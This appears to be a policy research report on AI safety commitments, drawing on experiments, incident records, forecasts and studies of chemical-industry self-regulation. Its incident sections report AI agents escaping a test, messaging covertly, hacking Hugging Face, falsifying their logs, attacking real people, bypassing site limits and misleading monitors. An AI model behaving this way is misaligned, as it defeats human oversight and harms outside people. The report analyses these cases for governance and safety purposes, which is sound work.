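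A model may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older, smaller model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but this test did not include them.

The results of simulated regulation also depend on which model is used. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play developers, regulators and users. When users could base their trust on a regulator's reputation, the games played by GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while trust stayed low in those played by Mistral Large.

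Language models also fail to reproduce the central finding that punishment raises contributions to a public good. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly reduced contributions among models of every size tested. Simulations like these may help predict how AI agents will behave when they negotiate or compete on behalf of companies, but they are poor evidence of how the companies themselves would respond to enforcement.

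### From students to companies

The leading AI developers deal with each other for years, much like the fixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Those groups cooperated more than groups whose members changed, but without punishment they still ended up contributing only 3.2 of 20 tokens. Repeated dealings alone are therefore unlikely to sustain an expensive promise. Unlike the students, however, developers don't know which round will be the last, so they have more reason to protect a relationship that might continue.

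Companies also lack a good way to punish one another. The students could fine a free-rider and keep contributing themselves. If a rival breaks a promise, a developer can criticise the rival or lobby for regulation, but the response written into competitor-contingent clauses is to relax the developer's own safeguards. In this respect, current AI commitments resemble the version of the game without punishment, in which cooperation collapses. Players in that version can respond directly to a free-rider only by no longer contributing, which also hurts everyone who was still cooperating.

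Anger seems to have motivated much of the students' punishment. When Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students how they would feel about a free-rider in a generous group, the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of annoyance. Executives get angry too, but they have to justify the cost of retaliation to their investors and lawyers. Public authorities are better placed to punish because enforcement is their job and they don't compete with companies for customers.

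Investors and lawyers probably make companies more calculating than the students in these experiments. If so, the experiments overstate how long companies will keep burdensome promises without sanctions, and understate how closely they will respond to the size of a penalty. The difference is one of degree, since some AI developers have made real sacrifices to keep a promise, and many of their employees care about safety for its own sake.

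The biggest difference between these experiments and AI governance is that students in the punishment rounds knew exactly how much each member of their group had contributed, so they could punish the right person. AI developers and regulators rarely know that much about each company's security or testing. The experimental case for sanctions is therefore strongest for promises that outsiders can already check, such as publishing a safety framework. For other promises, a regulator would first need inspectors to check compliance.

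## Incident records and the path from a broken commitment to loss of control

Records of what AI systems have done when something went wrong are the most direct evidence on whether broken promises would end with people losing control of AI. Race models and experiments provide little evidence on this, though they help predict whether one company's broken promise would lead others to break theirs.

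A broken commitment would have to pass through five steps to cause loss of control:

1. A developer omits a test or safeguard it promised.
2. It therefore uses or releases a hazardous system that it would otherwise have held back or protected better.
3. The system acts harmfully, or someone misuses it.
4. Defences outside the company fail.
5. People cannot regain control.

The second step is hard to show, because a company that skips a test may release the same model it would have released after running it.

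### What loss of control would take

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the fullest account of the last step, loss of control. It focuses on cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and sets aside a slower, "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system resisting it.

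Active loss of control could occur if a system is capable of undermining human control, has a propensity to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The necessary abilities probably include hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and continuing to run when people try to shut it down.

Safety commitments mostly affect the third condition. Skipping a safeguard gives a model more opportunity to act without making it more capable. If a company skips a test, it may not find out whether the first two conditions hold.

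In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In laboratories, models had shown early forms of the relevant abilities, but they lost track of long tasks and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. There was too little evidence to tell how far these abilities would grow, and experts disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible.

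Part of that assessment soon became outdated. Incidents disclosed since then include single runs in which a model worked on a hacking exercise for 10 to 34 hours. The part about persistence has held up better, since the published accounts of the incidents below do not describe any model copying itself elsewhere to survive a shutdown.

### The escape at OpenAI

The incident that came closest to loss of control was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, using isolated virtual computers and fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among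 those 198. The agents also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Some agents declined to take part and, in their reasoning, called the attack unethical.

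Hugging Face's defences failed, but it noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It turned to a Chinese AI model for help after American tools refused, presumably because their safeguards against attackers also blocked defenders. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the day OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

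OpenAI then regained control by stopping the tests and quarantining the main model's weights. But most of the attack on Hugging Face had already ended. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended together. OpenAI therefore showed that it could recover once it knew what was happening, but not that it could have stopped the attack in progress.

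The case is also the best available evidence that a missing safeguard can determine whether an incident is prevented. OpenAI uses software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the August version, which followed weeks of investigation, so the July version might have done worse. People had also missed an earlier chance. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not understand its significance.

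### Tests that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that month. Its *Incident Report* describes giving seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for 122 runs in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Nine of those ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

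In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had broken out of the test environment. AISI warned that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that human vigilance had prevented it where no reliable technical barrier existed.

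Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used replicas of the exercise to test whether its attacks were an innocent mistake. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The attack rate also did not fall when researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

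The behaviour varies a great deal between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Capable models therefore don't inevitably attack at a high rate, although nobody can be sure that replays predict what a model would do on the real internet.

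In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four more incidents, in which outside defences did fail. The same outside partner built all the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. A third model stopped when it realised its targets were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident at Irregular, a testing company, where a fictional target also shared its name with a real one.

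The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder, but some arose in ordinary research work rather than in hacking tests. Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model running commands on a university's server through a flaw in the server's software. Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while producing examples of tasks on web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

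### Disorder in public life

A system that did what its users asked harmed far more members of the public. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI owned both Grok and X, the platform that could have blocked the images. It tightened its restrictions after Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and British regulators opened an investigation.

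The Grok case involved serious harm on a huge scale but no loss of control, because xAI could change or switch off the tool at any time. In the OpenAI escape, the agents acted with much more independence, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products, and most people's lives went on as before.

The third and fourth steps alone can therefore cause wide disruption of public life, although none of the incidents here did. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real cyberattacks. They also warn that systematic data on how prevalent or severe AI-generated abuse is remain limited, so even the more common harms are hard to count.

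### Harm without a breach, and breaches without harm

None of these incidents clearly began with a broken commitment.

| Incident | Furthest step reached | Had the developer broken a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 4 | Not clearly |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 3 | No breach identified |
| Anthropic's misconfigured exercises | 4 | No breach identified |
| Claude on real websites | 3, with minor failures at 4 | No breach identified |
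| Grok's sexualised images | 4 | Outside the scope of its Seoul promises |

OpenAI's case is the most open to dispute. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not classified the research model behind the attack as Critical. A critic could argue that the agents came close to that level because they found and exploited unknown flaws in at least two real systems without human help, although the Critical level requires doing this to many well-defended systems.

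xAI's position is simpler. Its promises in Seoul concerned severe risks such as weapons and loss of control. A company could keep every one of those promises and still release a tool that millions of people used for abuse.

The AISI incident is more awkward because it arose from the kind of outside testing that companies had promised to allow. AISI removed the filters to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous, which made them more hazardous to test. Companies that keep their promises to test more thoroughly will create more of these situations. This is a reason to build safer test environments, as AISI has since been doing, rather than to test less. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sensibly calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

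Promised tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may not predict how they will behave afterwards.

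Most known breaches have caused no visible harm. Nobody has traced an injury to Google's late model card or xAI's overdue safety framework. This is unsurprising, since a company that hasn't published a document may still have run the tests and found nothing alarming. Skipped tests would matter more, but the public rarely learns of them.

Even a long run of harmless omissions would provide limited reassurance. If one omitted test in 200 let through a model that caused serious harm, twenty omissions would still pass without serious harm about 90% of the time. People who think the tests are unnecessary would therefore expect roughly the same record as people who think the tests prevent rare disasters.

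The evidence therefore supports several steps individually but only weakly supports the connection between them. Companies have broken promises, AI systems have acted harmfully, and outside defences have sometimes failed. The OpenAI case suggests that omitting a safeguard can allow an attack, but OpenAI had not clearly promised to use that safeguard in internal tests. No documented case shows a clear breach leading to serious harm of this kind, and none reaches the fifth step.

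### Why the past is a weak guide

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has since disclosed six more incidents and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI also cautioned that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

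Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily a company can miss one. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found transcripts the scan had missed, including a case from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

That result is only partly reassuring, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the search, and Anthropic found that a model's reasoning could mislead some of its AI monitors. One set of monitors would have missed the malicious software incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated.

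Harm can also take a long time to detect. Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first message an agent left for others and the alert that exposed the attack.

Early accounts may be wrong too. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that OpenAI found its agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

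Independent inquiries help, but companies still control much of what investigators can see. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could examine events only up to 13 July, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Legal duties to report incidents are still new, so most of the record depends on what companies chose to look for and disclose. The surge of reports in the summer of 2026 may reflect more dangerous models, more thorough searches or both.

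Even with complete reporting, the risk of a rare event such as loss of control would be hard to estimate. None of METR's 44 incidents is a known case of loss of control. If the incidents were independent and equally risky, the chance that the next one would be a loss of control could still be as high as 6.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater, because people managed to stop the models in past incidents, and the next incident may involve a more capable model with access to more important systems.

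### Warnings or successful containment

Researchers disagree about what the near misses mean. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes one group that sees the escape mainly as a security failure that better isolation and monitoring can prevent. Another group thinks that it exposed a deeper problem with how models pursue goals and that barriers alone will not be enough.

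Optimists can point to failures that companies caught and corrected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. After the July escape, it also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in the same kind of test. In a simulation based on Anthropic's incidents, the company's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

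But 30% is a high rate for a severely harmful action, and individual repairs may not last. After the service its agents had misused failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last warning shot people get. The agents also tried to falsify their records, which makes that worry more plausible because a model that did this well would leave investigators less to find.

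A near miss is evidence of successful containment only if a safeguard stopped it. AISI's safeguards partly worked. Staff shut down the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the unsanctioned activity had already lasted three days. The malicious code also failed to get through because one maintainer was paying attention, and future maintainers might not be. The attack on Hugging Face isn't evidence of successful containment, because Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did and most of the agents had stopped before OpenAI intervened.

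## Judgements and forecasts of experts, company staff and the public

Nobody has yet fully lost control of AI, so estimates of that risk depend heavily on judgement. Researchers have surveyed experts, and employees of AI companies have signed letters, resigned and talked to reporters. Most of these experts and employees were commenting on how dangerous AI is overall. Very few have estimated how much less dangerous it would be if companies kept their commitments, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to enforce them.

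### What forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Its panel started in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June.

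The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. A single plane crash could meet this definition. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, so these are mainly predictions about disruption of public life.

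The institute also asked about a much larger AI-related catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
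|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters said that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one on this scale could happen. The figures are a poor measure of the risk of loss of control because they include deaths from pandemics engineered with AI's help and exclude any loss of control that kills fewer people.

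The rapid scenario may deserve more weight than the experts gave it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later. One early success does not discredit a 60% forecast, but it suggests that many experts expected slower progress. The ninth round also closed before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

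Experts disagree widely, which the medians do not show. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people selected because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Because of how participants were selected, the gap does not show how common either view is.

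The sceptics in that study were mostly superforecasters. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* describes a similar split in another study, where the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. But superforecasters in the 2026 panel were slightly more worried than experts about the smaller harm event.

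Some researchers are far more alarmed than the panel. After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #194*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is real but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, and tells readers to be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal. Christiano has thought about the subject for much longer than most survey respondents, but a "material risk" could mean 2% or 30%.

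### Why overall risk is the wrong number

Suppose three forecasters all think there is an even chance that developers will keep their safety commitments, but differ on how dangerous AI is and how much the commitments help. The last column shows how each forecaster's overall estimate changes if enforcement raises the chance of compliance from 50% to 80%.

| Forecaster | Overall risk now | Risk if developers comply | Risk if they do not | Overall risk with enforcement |
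|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 19% | 21% | 19.4% |
| Ben | 20% | 5% | 35% | 11% |
| Carla | 3% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Ana and Ben would give the same answer in a survey, but enforcement reduces the risk by 9 percentage points on Ben's view and by only 0.6 on Ana's. Ana may believe that the promised safeguards would not contain a very capable system, however carefully companies applied them. Carla worries much less than Ana, yet on her view enforcement reduces the risk by 1.5 points, more than twice Ana's figure.

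Asking experts whether they approve of the commitments does not help either. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could halt work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but all three forecasters could agree with that.

A survey could ask for the risk with and without compliance, but even accurate answers might mislead. Suppose mild and fierce competition are equally likely, and the risk is 10% under mild competition and 30% under fierce competition, whether or not companies comply. If companies keep their promises 90% of the time when competition is mild and 10% of the time when it is fierce, the risk is 12% when they comply and 28% when they do not. Compliance appears to cut the risk by more than half, although it has no effect, because fierce competition raises both the risk and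 the chance of a breach. A better question would hold competition and the speed of AI progress fixed and vary only whether companies comply.

The institute's panel comes closest to this kind of question, but it varies the speed of progress and does not mention commitments.

### Letters, resignations and leaks

AI company employees know things about unreleased models and internal pressures that outside forecasters do not. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across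 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Signatories select themselves, so these percentages don't measure how many staff are worried. An employee who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the letter.

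Although the list of signatories is long, they also disagreed about how great the danger was and how to respond. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, thought the letter understated the danger. He also dismissed its call for time to develop security measures, because he considers such measures futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. His view is similar to Ana's, but he thinks the risk is much higher.

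The letter's signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as the race models assume. This is the letter's most useful point for judging voluntary commitments, and the signatories are in a good position to know. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and a company benefits if people believe that it cannot be expected to stop by itself.

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic replied, in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. Resigning is a greater sacrifice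 than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of sincerity, but it does not make a person's forecast more accurate.

In November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources described models that concealed their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

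OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even at a cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security.

The two dozen sources establish that serious concern exists at both companies, but not how many of their thousands of employees share it. Their accounts of the models' behaviour deserve more weight than their predictions, because the sources could observe the behaviour directly. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, promises that take effect at release, such as publishing a system card, would never apply, and the companies would appear fully compliant even though the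 danger inside them remained.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a harsher statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #86*.

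The signatories' names add little to the complaint about pledges, because anyone can check it against Anthropic's published policies, including the pause commitment it dropped. The signatories shared a distrust of Anthropic, but they did not share a forecast. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that they included both people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. Co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI also signed.

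### The case against the warnings

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, thinks warnings about the dangers of AI serve the companies that make them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shaping rules in its own favour, for example by supporting requirements that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, describes Sacks's view that AI is improving gradually in a competitive market and that the predictions of disaster were wrong.

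*Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that is sympathetic to Sacks, sets out his more specific point about Coxon. Coxon had revealed no hidden incident or document. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Sacks is right that this was a forecast about what competition might lead a company to do. It is not evidence that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

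The charge of capture is harder to assess. Albergotti concluded that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, particularly Anthropic, discourage their employees from discussing extinction, which he argues they would not do if they were using fear as marketing. But executives can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that hurt their rivals more. Their motives are a good reason to be careful with their advice on regulation, but matter much less when judging evidence that outsiders have examined, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack.

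Mistral, the French developer led by Arthur Mensch, complained to Axios about a different problem, that a few companies are deciding questions of safety for everyone in private. That concern would apply even if AI never escaped anyone's control, and a strict licensing system could make the problem worse.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He also argued that large language models were overrated and heading for a dead end. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that prediction hard to defend, although a model that can prove theorems will not necessarily resist human control.

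Both sides suspect that money has distorted the debate. Amuse on X points out that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, is also associated with a fund supporting groups that spread Coxon's warning. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows him directing them. The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund so much of the field. Either way, people who depend on the same donors are not fully independent, so neither their warnings nor their silence should be treated as independent evidence.

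### Public opinion and the threat of regulation

By the autumn of 2026, Americans had come to strongly support slowing AI. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In polling by David Shor, 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China.

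The question about survival is a better measure of concern than of probability, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably agree that AI "could" pose a threat. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for a number, people gave much lower odds of even a modest disaster than the experts did. None of these questions was about whether companies should regulate themselves, but support for immediate government action suggests that most voters do not think voluntary promises are enough.

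AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters in Shor's polling, roughly level with crime, although its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that does not change votes, so the background threat of legislation is weaker than the broad support for action would suggest.

Experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the question's criteria because Anthropic had already released both systems. Nolan reports that the government then forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, a restriction closer to what the question described.

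The forecasters disagreed about how voluntary restraint affects the chance of government action. Those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected restrictions later, arguing that governments have less need to act when companies hold back. If this second group is right, the threat of regulation gives companies a reason to keep their promises, as the pollution models assume. But if the first group is right, openly withholding a dangerous model may bring regulation closer, which gives companies a reason to stay quiet about the danger.

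## Statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries

Chemical makers, manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have run voluntary safety schemes for decades, and researchers have compared companies that joined some of these schemes with similar companies that stayed out.

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so differences between members and non-members may not be caused by the scheme. Suppose clean firms cut their pollution by 6% a year and dirty firms cut theirs by 2%, whether or not they join. The scheme will appear to work if mostly clean firms join, because members will improve faster than non-members, and it will appear to do harm if mostly dirty firms join, perhaps to improve their image. Some researchers studying audits and inspections have avoided this problem by assigning them to firms at random. Studies of voluntary schemes have to correct for it statistically,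 and their results depend a good deal on how they do so.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Unless they lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each firm's reputation depended on how the others behaved.

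The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and preparing for emergencies. The codes set procedures rather than results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

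AI companies' safety frameworks rely on self-assessment in much the same way.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American law requires plants to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, so the researchers had figures from before and after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

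The 130 firms that belonged in 1990 tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members. They were also larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which names they recognised. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was 0.045, which is small compared with the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, about 0.4.

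The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. But non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, the programme did reduce pollution, but mainly at those firms.

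The slower improvement among Responsible Care members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. This method can estimate the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not help its members improve than that it slowed their improvement.

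### Pollution and accidents at members' plants

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join Responsible Care, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, although nothing there had changed. If plants enrolled for such reasons pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

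"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

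That figure is uncertain. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Members' pollution per employee appeared to be about 20% higher before the draft corrected for selection, and 3% to 5% higher afterwards. The method could also give misleading results if a company that cleans up one plant passes the technology on to its others. The harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the study found a worthwhile benefit.

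King and Lenox suggest that joining a program to reduce pollution could lead a company to pollute more, because membership can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders who cannot tell members apart treat them all as responsible, so members face less pressure and make less effort. A published safety framework could similarly protect an AI developer from pressure, whether or not the developer follows it.

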